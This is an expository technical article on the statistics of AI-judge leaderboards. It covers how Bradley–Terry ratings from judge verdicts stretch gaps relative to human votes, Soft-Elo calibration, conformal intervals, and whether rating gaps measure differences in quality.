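Hit rates describe single items. A developer with a new AI system may instead want to know what rating it would get on a leaderboard of human votes, before anyone has voted on it. A Bradley–Terry fit to an AI judge's verdicts gives an estimate, but it can be far off even when the system's place in the order is right. In this invented example, the judge's verdicts double every gap:

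| System | Rating from human votes | Rating from a judge's verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1,600 | 1,700 |
| B | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| C | 1,400 | 1,300 |

The two sets of ratings have a rank correlation of 1. Their Pearson correlation is also 1, because it doesn't depend on the unit of the scale. But A has a 76% chance of beating C under the human ratings and a 91% chance under the judge-derived ratings.

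### Right order, stretched gaps

Kargi and Salinas (2026), in *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings*, measured this kind of error on 55 systems from a set of Chatbot Arena comparisons with human votes. Eight open-weight judges each scored about 25,000 comparisons. The judge graded both answers from 1 to 10 on six criteria, such as factuality and clarity, and the margin was the average difference between the two answers' grades. Kargi and Salinas ran each comparison in both answer orders and averaged the two margins. The sign of that average decided the winner, but if the margin changed sign when the answers were swapped, the comparison counted as a tie.

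One test imitated the arrival of a new system by leaving out one system at a time and fitting the ratings of the other 54. The missing system was then rated using the judge's verdicts on its comparisons, and the result was checked against the rating from human votes on the same comparisons.

The judges' ratings mostly matched the order of the human ratings, with rank correlations between 0.868 and 0.976, but differed from them by an average of 27.5 to 63.4 Elo points, depending on the judge. Judges that matched the order more closely did not always match the spacing more closely. Gemma 4 26B had the highest rank correlation but the second-largest error, while Llama 3.3 70B had the lowest correlation but the third-smallest error.

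Every judge tended to overrate strong systems and underrate weak ones. On average, ratings were 40 points too high for the strongest quarter of systems and 61 points too low for the weakest quarter, which adds about 100 points to the gap between them. If human votes put a system from each group 200 points apart, the judge's verdicts would put them about 300 apart, raising the stronger system's predicted win rate from 76% to 85%.

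More comparisons reduce the error only up to a point. The median judge's error was 123 points with five comparisons per system and 47 points with 200. It was still 47 with the full data, which has more than twice as many comparisons.

*JuStRank* (2024) had already found similar stretching with older judges. When people preferred one system to another about 80% of the time, the scores from Llama 3.1 405B tended to put it ahead more than 90% of the time. One possible reason is that human votes come from many people with different tastes, which pulls win rates towards 50%, while a single judge applies the same standards throughout. Judges may also rely on cues that identify a strong system. The data couldn't show which explanation was right. Judges that stretched the gaps more also tended to rank systems better (a correlation of 0.55), so a developer who picks a judge by its rank correlation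 may choose one that exaggerates differences.

*JuStRank* left ties out of its win rates, but ties may have added to the stretching in Kargi and Salinas's data, because a judge that declares fewer ties produces wider gaps between ratings. People declared a tie in about 40% of comparisons in that data, and the judges did so in 13% to 47%.

### Soft-Elo

Kargi and Salinas's repair, Soft-Elo, is a form of soft Bradley–Terry that uses calibrated margins. It replaces each verdict with a target between 0 and 1:

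$$\text{target for A} = \sigma(\beta \times \text{margin})$$

The target estimates the chance that people would prefer A. The constant $\beta$ is chosen to best predict human votes, so this is Platt's map without an intercept. Kargi and Salinas exclude human ties and any votes on the system under test when they fit $\beta$, so a new system needs no human votes of its own.

For the judge Qwen3-32B, $\beta$ was 0.50. If this judge scores A two points above B, the target is σ(0.50 × 2) = σ(1) = 0.73, so A gets 0.73 of a win instead of a whole one. If the lead is 0.4 points, A gets 0.55 of a win.

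Suppose A and B meet four times, with margins of 2, 2, 0.4 and −0.4. Plain verdicts give A three wins out of four, a lead of 191 Elo points. The soft targets are 0.73, 0.73, 0.55 and 0.45, and their average of 0.62 gives A a lead of 82 points.

This works because the fitted strengths depend on total wins. If the targets match how often people prefer each answer, the totals should match the human totals too, apart from the effect of ties.

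| Judge | Rank correlation, plain verdicts | Average error, plain verdicts | Average error, Soft-Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.943 | 63.4 | 17.1 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.976 | 55.9 | 15.7 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.926 | 48.2 | 21.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.968 | 47.4 | 14.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.967 | 46.0 | 13.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.868 | 43.9 | 24.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.956 | 34.5 | 19.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.968 | 27.5 | 16.7 |

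Across the eight judges, the average error fell from 45.9 to 17.9 points, and no rank correlation changed by more than 0.012. The human ratings are uncertain, but when Kargi and Salinas resampled the human votes 200 times, Soft-Elo had the smaller error every time. Votes on a few systems were enough to fit $\beta$. In a test with three judges, the error was 19.2 points using votes on five systems and 17.8 using votes on 44.

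Fitting $\beta$ also improved the probabilities for single comparisons. With Qwen3-32B, treating the margin as log-odds ($\beta=1$) gave a calibration error of 0.14, and fitting $\beta$ reduced it to 0.03. That was the lowest error among the eight judges, which averaged 0.05. The highest was 0.10 for Qwen3.5-27B, even though its ratings were the most accurate. The 0.10 may be unreliable, because Kargi and Salinas report it alongside 60.8% agreement between this judge and people but elsewhere give 74.5% for what appears to be the same quantity.

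The fitted constant also adjusts for the units of the grading scale. When three judges graded from 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 100, $\beta$ was about a hundred times as large. Across five grading formats, each judge's Soft-Elo error varied by at most 3.1 points, while its error with plain verdicts varied by 14 to 28 points.

### Margins or simple shrinkage?

Kargi and Salinas attribute the stretching mainly to lost information, because a plain verdict counts a 9–8 win the same as an 8–2 win. One of their own tests points to a simpler explanation. When they ignored the margin and counted every win as 0.75 and every loss as 0.25, the average error was 17.5 points, compared with 17.8 for Soft-Elo in the same test.

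The comparison favors the constant, because 0.75 was chosen after seeing which value gave the smallest error. But when people and judges both picked a winner, they agreed 72% to 78% of the time, so a developer could probably have arrived at a similar constant from the votes alone. The main fault of plain verdicts seems to be that they treat a preference as certain when people share it only about three-quarters of the time.

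Majority voting makes the spacing worse. When Kargi and Salinas took the most common verdict of all eight judges, the rank correlation rose from a single-judge average of 0.936 to 0.958, but the error also rose, from 47.6 points to 56.0. Voting removes some of the judges' noise, which improves the order but also makes the win rates more extreme. Averaging the judges' calibrated probabilities instead gave a correlation of 0.963 and an error of 15.9 points, but required eight judgements per comparison.

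Soft-Elo slightly overcorrects. It rated the strongest quarter of systems 24 points too low on average and the weakest quarter 12 points too high. A likely reason is that the judge's margin doesn't reflect everything people notice. Suppose people agree with the judge in 73% of all cases with a margin of 2, but in 80% of those where the judge favours a much stronger system. Soft-Elo uses 0.73 for all of them, so the strongest systems get too few wins.

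### Split conformal prediction

An average error of 18 points doesn't say how far off the rating of a particular new system might be. Split conformal prediction uses the errors on past systems to build an interval for the new system's human rating. Kargi and Salinas used 27 calibration systems, which had both human and judge-derived ratings, and aimed for 90% coverage. The steps are:

1. For each calibration system, take the absolute difference between its judge-derived rating and its human rating.
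2. Divide the difference by the standard error of the judge-derived rating, estimated by bootstrapping the system's comparisons.
3. Sort the 27 results and take number ⌈0.9 × 28⌉ = 26, counting from the smallest. Call it $q$.
4. Give the new system an interval of $q$ standard errors on either side of its judge-derived rating.

If $q$ is 4 and the new system has a rating of 1,520 with a standard error of 10, the interval runs from 1,480 to 1,560.

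The method assumes that the new system is exchangeable with the calibration systems, as if someone had drawn all 28 from one pool in random order. The new system's scaled error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 28. The interval misses only if that rank is 27 or 28, so it succeeds with probability 26/28, or 93%. This probability holds for any distribution of errors, even if the judge is biased. Larger errors relative to the standard errors increase $q$ and widen the intervals.

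Kargi and Salinas tested the intervals on the other 28 systems and repeated this with five random splits. Coverage was 88.6% to 97.9% with plain verdicts and 92.1% to 96.4% with Soft-Elo, depending on the judge. The typical interval was 132 to 261 points wide with plain verdicts and 74 to 143 with Soft-Elo, a reduction of 39% to 70%. If a system's estimated rating equals its opponent's, the narrowest of these intervals corresponds to a win probability between 45% and 55%, and the widest to one between 32% and 68%.

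The guarantee is for marginal coverage, which is an average over systems. Intervals that covered every system in the weaker three-quarters but only 60% of those in the strongest quarter would still average 90% coverage. This matters because Soft-Elo's results were most biased, and varied most between judges, for the strongest systems, which are often the ones developers most want to rate.

The guarantee also holds only on average across possible calibration sets, and a developer has just one. With 27 calibration systems, about 23% of possible sets would give intervals that cover fewer than 90% of new systems.

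### Other leaderboards and later systems

As with any calibration map, these results may not hold if the systems or prompts change. Kargi and Salinas tested Soft-Elo on a newer set of Arena comparisons and on ComparIA, a French-language leaderboard. For the five non-Qwen judges, reusing the original $\beta$ raised the average error by less than one point on either leaderboard.

Reusing $q$ was much riskier. Intervals meant to cover 90% of systems covered 71% on the newer Arena data and 82% on ComparIA. Recalculating $q$ from human ratings on each leaderboard raised coverage to 94% and 95%, respectively. A developer who moves to a new leaderboard may therefore be able to keep the old $\beta$, but still needs human ratings for a new set of calibration systems.

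Soft-Elo did better than plain verdicts at rating systems that arrived later. Kargi and Salinas fitted everything on systems that had appeared by a cutoff date, then rated the newcomers. Soft-Elo's intervals covered 93.0% of the newcomers, compared with 77.8% for plain verdicts, and its average error was 25.1 points instead of 67.2. All three cutoff dates were in May 2025, so the test is weak evidence about changes over a year or more.

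The two Qwen judges failed on ComparIA in a way that the average error hides:

| Judge | Average error, plain | Average error, Soft-Elo | Rank correlation, plain | Rank correlation, Soft-Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 82.9 | 47.8 | 0.845 | 0.660 |
| Qwen3-32B | 62.4 | 49.7 | 0.808 | 0.577 |

Their margins barely predicted how often people agreed with them, so the fitted $\beta$ values were only 0.14 and 0.13. At 0.13, even a margin of 2 gives a target of 0.56. Almost every comparison becomes a near-tie, and the ratings bunch around the average.

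Bunching the ratings close together can reduce the average error without making them more useful. On the original data, counting every win as 0.55 bunched the ratings and gave an average error of 40.9 points, compared with 45.8 for plain verdicts. The error from giving every system the same rating is therefore a useful benchmark.

A developer could have suspected Qwen3-32B's failure without human votes, because the model changed its preferred answer in 46.8% of comparisons when the answers swapped places. Qwen3.5-27B was more stable, so a developer would have needed human votes to discover that its margins carried little information.

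A single $\beta$ also cannot correct a judge that favours particular systems, because it applies the same conversion to every comparison. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* tested five newer judges on nine systems and found rank correlations with human votes from 0.217 for GPT-6 Luna to 0.967 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. With a win counted as 1 and a loss as 0, Luna scored Anthropic's systems 0.245 higher than people did in comparisons with other companies' systems. Luna ran with its reasoning turned off, which may have hurt its performance, and nine systems are too few to estimate the correlations precisely. Still, the results show that even agreement with people on the order of systems depends on the judge.

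### Judges and people on a Rasch scale

On the Arena data, a single constant corrected most of the mismatch in spacing between judge-derived and human ratings. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) found a mismatch between AI and human ratings of hate speech that no single constant could correct.

They used a Rasch model, which comes from educational testing and is closely related to Bradley–Terry. Where Bradley–Terry compares two items with each other, this model compares an item with a question about it. Suppose rater $j$ answers question $i$ about comment $n$ by choosing a grade, such as "agree" or "strongly agree". The log-odds of choosing grade $k$ over the grade below it are

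$$\ln\frac{P(\text{grade } k)}{P(\text{grade } k-1)} = \theta_n - \delta_i - \alpha_j - \tau_k$$

Here $\theta_n$ is how hateful the comment is, $\delta_i$ is the question's difficulty (how hateful a comment has to be before raters say yes), $\alpha_j$ is the rater's severity, and $\tau_k$ is the threshold for moving up to grade $k$. If a yes/no question has a difficulty of 1 and a threshold of 0, a rater with a severity of 0 has a 73% chance (log-odds of 1) of saying yes to a comment with $\theta_n = 2$. A rater with a severity of 1 has a 50% chance.

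Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, recommend this kind of model for AI judges' grades. It separates the effect of a judge's strictness from the quality of the answer, and it doesn't assume that the steps between grades are equal.

Sachdeva and Boudol started with 50,070 social media comments about which 11,143 people had answered ten questions, ranging from whether a comment was negative to whether it called for genocide. Nine language models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, answered the same questions about 5,990 of the comments. Sachdeva and Boudol then fitted the statistical model separately to the people's answers and the language models' answers, which gave two scales.

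The human and language-model scales ordered the comments similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.916. After Sachdeva and Boudol lined up the scales at the question about sentiment, the questions about disrespect, attacks and insults had similar spacing on both, but those about dehumanisation, violence and genocide were much further apart on the language models' scale. Two questions also changed rank. Relative to the other questions, the language models labelled comments "hate speech" more readily than human raters did, and dehumanising less readily.

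For example, about 88% of both the people and the language models judged one comment about violence against disabled people to be violent, but 75% of the people and only 11% of the models judged it genocidal. Sachdeva and Boudol suggest that language models read the severe questions more literally than people do and apply the general label of hate speech more broadly.

Some of the wider spacing could come from a difference in units. As in the Bradley–Terry model, less noisy raters produce larger gaps, and Sachdeva and Boudol shifted the scales to match at one point but didn't rescale them. However, a change of unit would also widen the gaps between the mild questions, and it couldn't change the order of any questions.

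Correcting for strictness wouldn't be enough either. On the human scale, all nine language models were less strict than the median person, meaning they flagged comments more readily. Yet they were generally stricter on the most severe questions than their overall strictness implied, and less strict on the hate-speech question. Making every model stricter by a fixed amount would therefore make some mismatches worse.

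For the questions on dehumanisation, violence and genocide, the thresholds between the language models' grades were out of order, so at least one grade was never the most likely answer, however hateful the comment. The models still agreed with each other fairly well about violence (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.758, where 1 is perfect agreement). People also had trouble with some of these grades, and the human scale reduced all three questions to yes or no.

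The study covers comments written by people on one subject, mostly in English, so the same distortions may not appear when judges grade AI systems' answers. In this study, however, the rank correlation was above 0.9 even though the distortions were present.

### Reporting order and spacing separately

Anyone who publishes judge-derived ratings should report how well they match human ratings in order and, separately, in spacing. A rank correlation is enough for the order. For the spacing, they should give the average error alongside the error from giving every system the same rating. They can also fit a line to the judge-derived ratings against the human ones and report its slope, which is 1 if the gaps match on average and 2 in the invented example of A, B and C. A plot of the errors against the human ratings can show whether the stretching is even or concentrated at one end.

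*Decentralized Arena* (2026), in which 66 language models judge one another, reports its agreement with people as a correlation of up to 97%. Doubling every gap between the models' ratings would not change that figure, whether it is a rank correlation or a Pearson correlation.

Arena (2026), the organisation behind Chatbot Arena, gives evidence on both order and spacing for AutoEval, a set of provisional ratings it introduced in July. A reward model trained on millions of human votes scores a new system's answers against those of other systems, and the score margins are used as soft votes, much as in Soft-Elo. For systems released after the training data ended, Arena reports a rank correlation above 0.98 with the ratings from human votes. It also reports that most AutoEval ratings were well within the human ratings' confidence intervals. This second result is evidence about spacing, but an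 average error would be more precise because a wide interval can contain a badly placed rating.

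## Does a larger gap mean a larger difference in quality?

Even if a judge reproduced the spacing of a human leaderboard exactly, its gaps might not measure amounts of quality, because the human ratings are Bradley–Terry strengths too. Suppose that on both scales A leads B by 200 Elo points and B leads C by 100. A then beats B 76% of the time, and B beats C 64% of the time. It is tempting to add that A's advantage in quality over B is twice B's advantage over C. That conclusion needs four assumptions:

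1. The verdicts follow the model, with one strength per item.
2. The judge's errors are equally large for every pair.
3. A preference is more reliable exactly when the difference in quality is larger.
4. The quality that the judge compares is the quality that matters for the decision.

Cycles and position bias show that AI judges sometimes depart from the Bradley–Terry model, but even when a judge fits it perfectly, equal gaps in score can correspond to very different gaps in quality. Suppose four answers are worth $1, $2, $100 and $200 to a customer, and a judge's odds of picking one answer over another equal the ratio of their values. The model describes this judge exactly. The judge prefers the $2 answer to the $1 answer two times in three, and the $200 answer to the $100 answer equally often, so the score gap is 0.69 for both pairs, although the difference in value is $1 for the first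 pair and $100 for the second.

### Some pairs are easier to compare

In an experiment published in 1969 by Amos Tversky and Edward Russo, prison inmates in Michigan saw pairs of rectangles and picked the one with the larger area. *Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) uses three of the rectangles to show how similarity affects choices. Two had equal areas but different shapes, and the inmates picked each half the time when comparing them. The third was slightly larger than both. The inmates picked it 85% of the time against the rectangle with a similar shape and 67% of the time against the other. The difference in area was the same in both comparisons, but the log-odds of picking the larger rectangle were 1.73 and 0.71.

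Choices about money show the same pattern. In another experiment that He and Natenzon describe, students were about equally likely to choose either of two lotteries. They chose a third lottery 95% of the time over the one it was plainly better than, but only 78% of the time over the other.

He and Natenzon study a model that explains such results by dividing the difference in value by a measure of how unlike the two options are:

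$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = F\!\left(\frac{u_i-u_j}{d_{ij}}\right)$$

Here $u$ is an option's value, $d$ is the distance between two options, and $F$ is an increasing function such as the logistic. If $F$ is logistic, the Bradley–Terry gap for a pair is the difference in their values divided by $d$. The gap can be large because the values are far apart or because $d$ is small, which makes the options easy to compare. In *Similarity and Comparison Complexity*, Shubatt and Yang (2024) built measures of how hard two options are to compare, and these predicted people's errors and inconsistency in experiments.

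Replacing the logistic curve with another one wouldn't solve the problem, because any model that turns the difference between two strengths into a win probability implies strong stochastic transitivity. Under this rule, if A beats B and B beats C, each at least half the time, then A's win rate against C must be at least the higher of those two rates. The rectangle results violate this rule, because the largest rectangle should have won at least 85% of the time against both of the others. Rieskamp, Busemeyer and Mellers (2006), in *Extending the Bounds of Rationality*, credit Tversky and Russo with showing that the rule is logically equivalent to a form of independence from irrelevant alternatives.

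The objection that the Plackett–Luce model mishandles near-duplicates goes back to the economist Gérard Debreu in 1960. Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer (2014) explain it with a red bus, a yellow bus and a train, where a traveller is equally likely to choose either option from any two. The pairwise gaps are all zero, and the problem appears only when the traveller chooses among all three. The rectangles show that similarity can also distort pairwise gaps.

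### The typo and the better essay

Suppose that in 99 of 100 trials, a judge prefers an essay to a copy with one typo added. In 70 of 100 trials, it prefers a much better essay in a different style to the original. The typo produces a gap of 4.60, or 798 Elo points, and the better essay produces a gap of 0.85, or 147 points. If gaps measured differences in quality, one typo would matter more than five times as much as the better writing.

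The judge is consistent about the typo because the two copies are otherwise identical. If it overrates the argument, it does so equally in both copies, and the errors cancel. But the two different essays have different strengths and weaknesses, so a small change in how the judge weighs them can reverse the verdict.

Now add a comparison between the better essay and the copy with the typo. The typo should barely matter here, so suppose the judge picks the better essay in 71 of 100 trials. A Bradley–Terry fit to all three pairs gives:

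| Pair | Observed share | Fitted win probability | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better essay against original | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.19 |
| Original against copy with typo | 0.99 | 0.84 | 1.64 |
| Better essay against copy with typo | 0.71 | 0.86 | 1.83 |

Every fitted probability is off by 15 points, and the typo now appears to matter more than eight times as much as the better writing.

The formula with distances can match all three shares. With a logistic $F$, one solution has an advantage of 2 for the better essay, a penalty of 0.1 for the typo, a distance of 2.36 between the two essays, and a distance of 0.02 between the two copies. Because distances must obey the triangle inequality, the three shares also imply that the typo's penalty must be between about 5% and 7% of the better essay's advantage. But if the last count had been 73 instead of 71, the range would be 14% to 22%, so a developer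 would need far more than 100 trials per pair to rely on this estimate.

People can also prefer a trivial improvement as consistently as an important one. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) compares correcting an obvious spelling mistake with replacing dangerous medical advice. In both cases, people would choose the better version nearly every time, so the Bradley–Terry model would treat the two improvements as about equally important.

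Even a correctly measured gap may be in a quality that doesn't matter to the person using the ranking. A judge that compares essays on persuasiveness could measure persuasiveness perfectly and still be little help to an editor who cares about accuracy. Leaderboards also usually count each prompt equally, although an error in a contract may do far more harm than a dull birthday poem.

### What the gap does measure

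The gap between two ratings has a definite meaning even if it doesn't measure how much better one system is. He and Natenzon note that economists often treat a choice probability as the share of a population that prefers one option. Over a fixed population of prompts or voters, the gap is the log-odds that one system wins the next comparison. On this reading, the gap between the clean copy and the one with the typo is correct, because the judge does pick the clean copy 99 times in 100.

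A company that wants to give as many users as possible the answer they prefer can choose its default chatbot by win rate alone. But win rate doesn't measure how much better the preferred answer is. Suppose A beats B on 90 prompts, saving the user a minute each time, and B beats A on 10 prompts, saving an hour each time. A leads by 2.20 in log-odds, but B saves 600 minutes in total and A saves 90.

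Sood (2026), in *From Scores to Signs*, recommends win rates because judges are often better at comparing answers than at scoring them. In a public sample of Landesberg and Narayan's data, the judge scored 61% of 480 answers at exactly 0.85, and its scores had a correlation of only 0.39 with the reference labels. When the judge's scores for two answers differed, though, the higher-scored answer was better 73.6% of the time. For answers to the same prompt, the higher-scored answer was better in 22 of 26 comparisons, but 18 of the 26 involved a system instructed to be unhelpful, and the judge was right on only four of the other eight. Sood also accepts that win rates alone are not enough for cost-benefit calculations.

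### Checking the gaps

A developer can check whether the log-odds add up across three answers, as they must if one scale explains the verdicts. Multiplying probabilities around the triangle gives the same test:

$$P(A{>}B)\,P(B{>}C)\,P(C{>}A) = P(B{>}A)\,P(C{>}B)\,P(A{>}C)$$

*A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule* extends this product rule to longer cycles and to data with some comparisons missing. In the essay example, the first two log-odds add to 5.44, but the observed value for the third pair is 0.90. The difference is more than four times its standard error of about 1.05.

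A clear failure means that no single set of strengths can describe the verdicts, so the fitted gaps can't be amounts on one scale. Passing is weaker evidence that they are. The judge of the $1, $2, $100 and $200 answers passes perfectly, although equal gaps stand for very different amounts of money. A judge can also pass because all the answers are about equally different from each other, so the test should include some near-copies.

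Another check is to change the judge, prompt or comparison set and see whether the gaps stay consistent. Judges differ in how noisy they are, so between judges it is better to compare the ratios of gaps. If one judge puts A twice as far from B as B is from C, another should do the same. When only the comparison set changes, the gaps themselves should stay the same. They change in the essay example, where adding the copy with the typo cuts the better essay's lead over the original from 0.85 to 0.19.

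*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) proposes a formal version of this check for judges that give grades. Choi, Park and colleagues add typos, line breaks or synonyms to the judge's prompt, then fit a model in which each prompt version has its own thresholds between grades but each item's quality stays the same. To pass, a judge must have a similar spread of quality within its grades under every version, and at least 70% of the variation in estimated quality must be real rather than estimation error.

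For judges that pass, they compare the range of quality the judge distinguishes with the range people distinguish. But both fits assume that quality has a standard deviation of about 1 across items, so this comparison can't show whether a judge stretches every gap by the same factor.

Gaps that remain after these changes aren't specific to one prompt or judge. They may still reflect how noticeable a difference is rather than how much it affects quality, since every judge might find typos easy to spot.

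The most informative check is to test whether the gaps predict something measured independently of the judge. For example, a developer could measure how many minutes an editor needs to make each answer publishable, then plot the difference in minutes between two answers against their gap. If the points follow a straight line through zero, equal gaps mean equal differences in editing time. If they follow a consistent curve, the developer could still convert gaps into minutes. But if the typo's gap of 4.60 corresponds to five seconds and the better essay's gap of 0.85 to an hour, no sensible conversion exists.

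If larger gaps predicted larger differences in editing time, that result would apply only to editing time and to similar pairs. Editing time would not reflect the harm from a false claim that the editor overlooks, because the editor spends no time correcting it.

### Asking how much better

Developers can also ask for the size of a difference directly, but the answers have scale problems too. When Licht and colleagues had language models rate the negativity of political advertisements from 1 to 9, Llama-3.3-70B gave most of them a 1 or an 8. Different models also spread their ratings differently, so their distances can't all be right. No model's ratings matched the distribution of human Bradley–Terry strengths, though those strengths are estimated from choices and don't prove the true distances either.

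It may be easier to say whether a preference is strong or weak than to say exactly how large it is. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) uses labels of this kind, which many datasets already contain. Such a label shows only that a difference passed some threshold, which may vary from person to person.

In the deck-of-cards method, people place more cards between two levels when the gap seems larger. *Bayesian Deck-of-cards-based Ordinal Regression with Sequential Preference Elicitation* (2026) estimates the strength that each number of cards represents, so six cards need not represent twice as much as three. A typo would get few cards, even if people reliably noticed it. But the model assumes equally large errors for every pair, which is hard to reconcile with the rectangles.

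*ResponseRank* (2025) avoids the extra question by using response times as a signal of preference strength. It recovered differences in value better than a Bradley–Terry model, and its advantage was largest when the signal was least noisy. However, speed may have the same weakness as reliability, because people can spot a typo quickly even if it barely affects quality.

### Willingness to pay

Whitfill and Slocum want developers to ask people how much money an improvement is worth. They first prove that choices alone can't always identify which model a developer prefers. Suppose two models differ on two prompts, and each model is better on one. Two developers might agree about which answer is better on each prompt but prefer different models because they disagree about which prompt matters more. Their choice data would be identical, so any training method that uses only choices would select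 the same model for both, and one developer would get the wrong model.

This proves that no such method works for every possible set of priorities, though such methods may still work in most cases. The proof also assumes that choices are free of noise. If choices were noisy in exactly the way the Bradley–Terry model assumes, their frequencies would reveal the sizes of the differences. Whitfill and Slocum reply with the spelling and medical examples, and add that real datasets typically contain only one comparison of each pair, so there is no frequency to measure.

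Five raters then made more than 25,000 judgements, stating the most they would pay to get the better answer instead of the worse one. For some pairs, they instead gave the value relative to a reference improvement. Giving these values took about 6% to 10% longer than just choosing the better answer. Replacing a spreadsheet error message with a full answer about data structures was valued at 6.34, while a more formal and informative explanation of "nuclear family" was valued at 0.13.

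Whitfill and Slocum used these amounts to modify direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a language model on choices. Their clearest test used models that differed on only three prompts, so that raters could say which model they preferred overall. In this setting, DPO is equivalent to counting which model wins more prompts, and the modified version is equivalent to adding up the money. Over 401 cases, adding up the money selected the preferred model 90.3% of the time, compared with 83.3% for counting wins. In the 48 cases where the methods disagreed, adding up the money was right 92% of the time and counting wins 33%. Both methods were counted as right if the rater had no preference. This supports the idea that amounts carry information that choices lack. But Whitfill and Slocum had piloted several designs and expanded this one after it looked promising, which makes a lucky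 result more likely.

In full training runs on the same kind of data, the two versions produced the preferred answer about equally often, 51.6% of the time with amounts and 51.1% without. Weighted by willingness to pay, the figures were 56.7% and 52.8%. The version trained without amounts did better on differences of style, 66.7% to 55.6%, as expected if the amounts shifted training towards more important improvements. The benefit depended heavily on one training setting. At one value, the unweighted figures were 65% with amounts and 50% without, and at another they were both 34%.

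Whitfill and Slocum also compared how well two models predicted the stated amounts, one trained only on choices and the other on the amounts themselves. The model trained on amounts had a 56% smaller squared error on new pairs, though some advantage was inevitable because it was trained to minimise squared error. Whitfill and Slocum also argue that Bradley–Terry implies a logistic distribution of amounts, and that the actual amounts cluster more tightly. This is weak evidence, because Bradley–Terry assumes logistic errors in repeated comparisons of the same pair and makes no assumption about how gaps vary across pairs.

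The amounts are uncertain. No money changed hands, only one rater priced each pair in the training data, and agreement between raters on a small separate set was about 67%. Whitfill and Slocum suggest dividing each rater's amounts by their standard deviation to put the raters on one scale, but then a rater who cares a great deal about every difference looks the same as one who barely cares about any.

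Prices can also contradict choices. In *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) asked people to choose between a bet with a good chance of winning and a bet with a larger prize, and to put a price on each. People who chose the safer bet often put a higher price on the other one. Lichtenstein and Slovic suggest that people start from the prize and adjust downwards when they set a price, but have no such starting point when they choose. If the same thing happened with AI answers, even the order implied by willingness to pay could be wrong. The effect may be weaker for AI answers, since most don't come with a dollar figure to start from.

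## Decisions that need an order, a probability or a size

Many decisions don't need the size of a difference at all. The table sorts common decisions by what they require.

| Decision | What the judge's output must provide | What to measure when testing the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the best of several answers | The order, at least at the top of each list | How often the top answer is the best one, and how much quality the wrong picks lose |
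| Send doubtful cases to a person | A calibrated probability of error | How often errors occur among cases with similar probabilities |
| Accept every answer that meets a standard | An absolute level | How often the judge accepts bad answers and rejects good ones |
| Pay for an improvement, divide a budget or weight rewards in training | The size of the difference, in a unit that means the same everywhere | Gains in money, time or another outcome |

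A judge can do well on one row and badly on another, so it makes sense to settle the decision before choosing the judge.

### Picking the best answer

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that a reward model used for picking answers only has to put them in the right order, a property they call order consistency. If the model's score $\hat r$ always orders answers as their true quality $r$ does, then $\hat r = h(r)$ for some strictly increasing function $h$, and the answer with the highest score is also the best one. For example, three answers with true values of 1, 2 and 10 could get scores of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.21, and the developer would still pick the right one. The Bradley–Terry formula is optional on this view. They also train an ordinary classifier to predict whether an answer won its comparison, without giving it the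 competing answer, and use its output as the score.

The argument is correct for a perfect order, which also ranks answers to different prompts against each other. Someone choosing among answers to one prompt needs only the best of them to come first.

A nearly perfect order is harder to guarantee. Developers train models on people's choices, which contain mistakes. Sun, Shen and Ton prove a bound on how well a model that matches those choices also matches the true order, but the bound applies only if the model agrees with more than 85% of the choices. In their example of two answers sampled from one language model, people choose the better answer between 67.5% and 84.3% of the time, depending on their skill and on how much the answers vary. Even a model that always picked the better answer would agree with at most 84.3% of those choices, so the bound wouldn't apply to it.

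### A good correlation can hide poor choices

In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) tested how well GPT-5 picks the best of four answers to the same prompt. GPT-5 scored the answers to 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts from 0 to 100. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, but it picked the best answer only 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

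Landesberg also measured recovery, the share of the possible gain that the judge's picks achieve:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{average quality of the judge's picks} - \text{average quality of random picks}}{\text{average quality of the best answers} - \text{average quality of random picks}}$$

GPT-5's recovery was 21.0%. Recovery can be negative even for a judge that picks good answers. In an example from Landesberg, four answers have qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A random pick averages 0.74, so a judge that picks the second-best answer, at 0.70, has a recovery of −27%.

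The correlation was misleading because most of the variation was between prompts. Some prompts got poor answers from every system, and both GPT-5's scores and the reference scores were low on those prompts. Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81% in the reference scores. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation was only 0.27. Given those variance shares, agreement within prompts contributes about 0.06 of the overall correlation of 0.47, and only that part helps with picking an answer.

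Ties were another problem, because GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores and gave both answers the same score in 67% of the pairs. When Landesberg asked it to compare the two answers directly on 7,000 pairs, ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9% and recovery rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. The gain is less certain with four answers. Adding up the available pairwise verdicts raised recovery from 20.7% to 51.3%, but hardly any prompt had all six comparisons. In a stricter test that ran every comparison and counted the tokens used, pairwise judging did worse than scoring.

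Recalibrating the scores doesn't help with picking. Isotonic regression can't reverse the judge's order, and across five judges it raised the overall correlation by about 23% on average but lowered recovery by 0.3 percentage points.

The choice of test answers can also make a judge look better than it is. The data had a fifth system that deliberately gave bad answers. Including it raised GPT-5's overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 and its recovery from 21.0% to 67.2%, although GPT-5 was no better at telling the other four systems apart. A developer should therefore test a judge on answers that are as similar to each other as the ones it will have to choose between.

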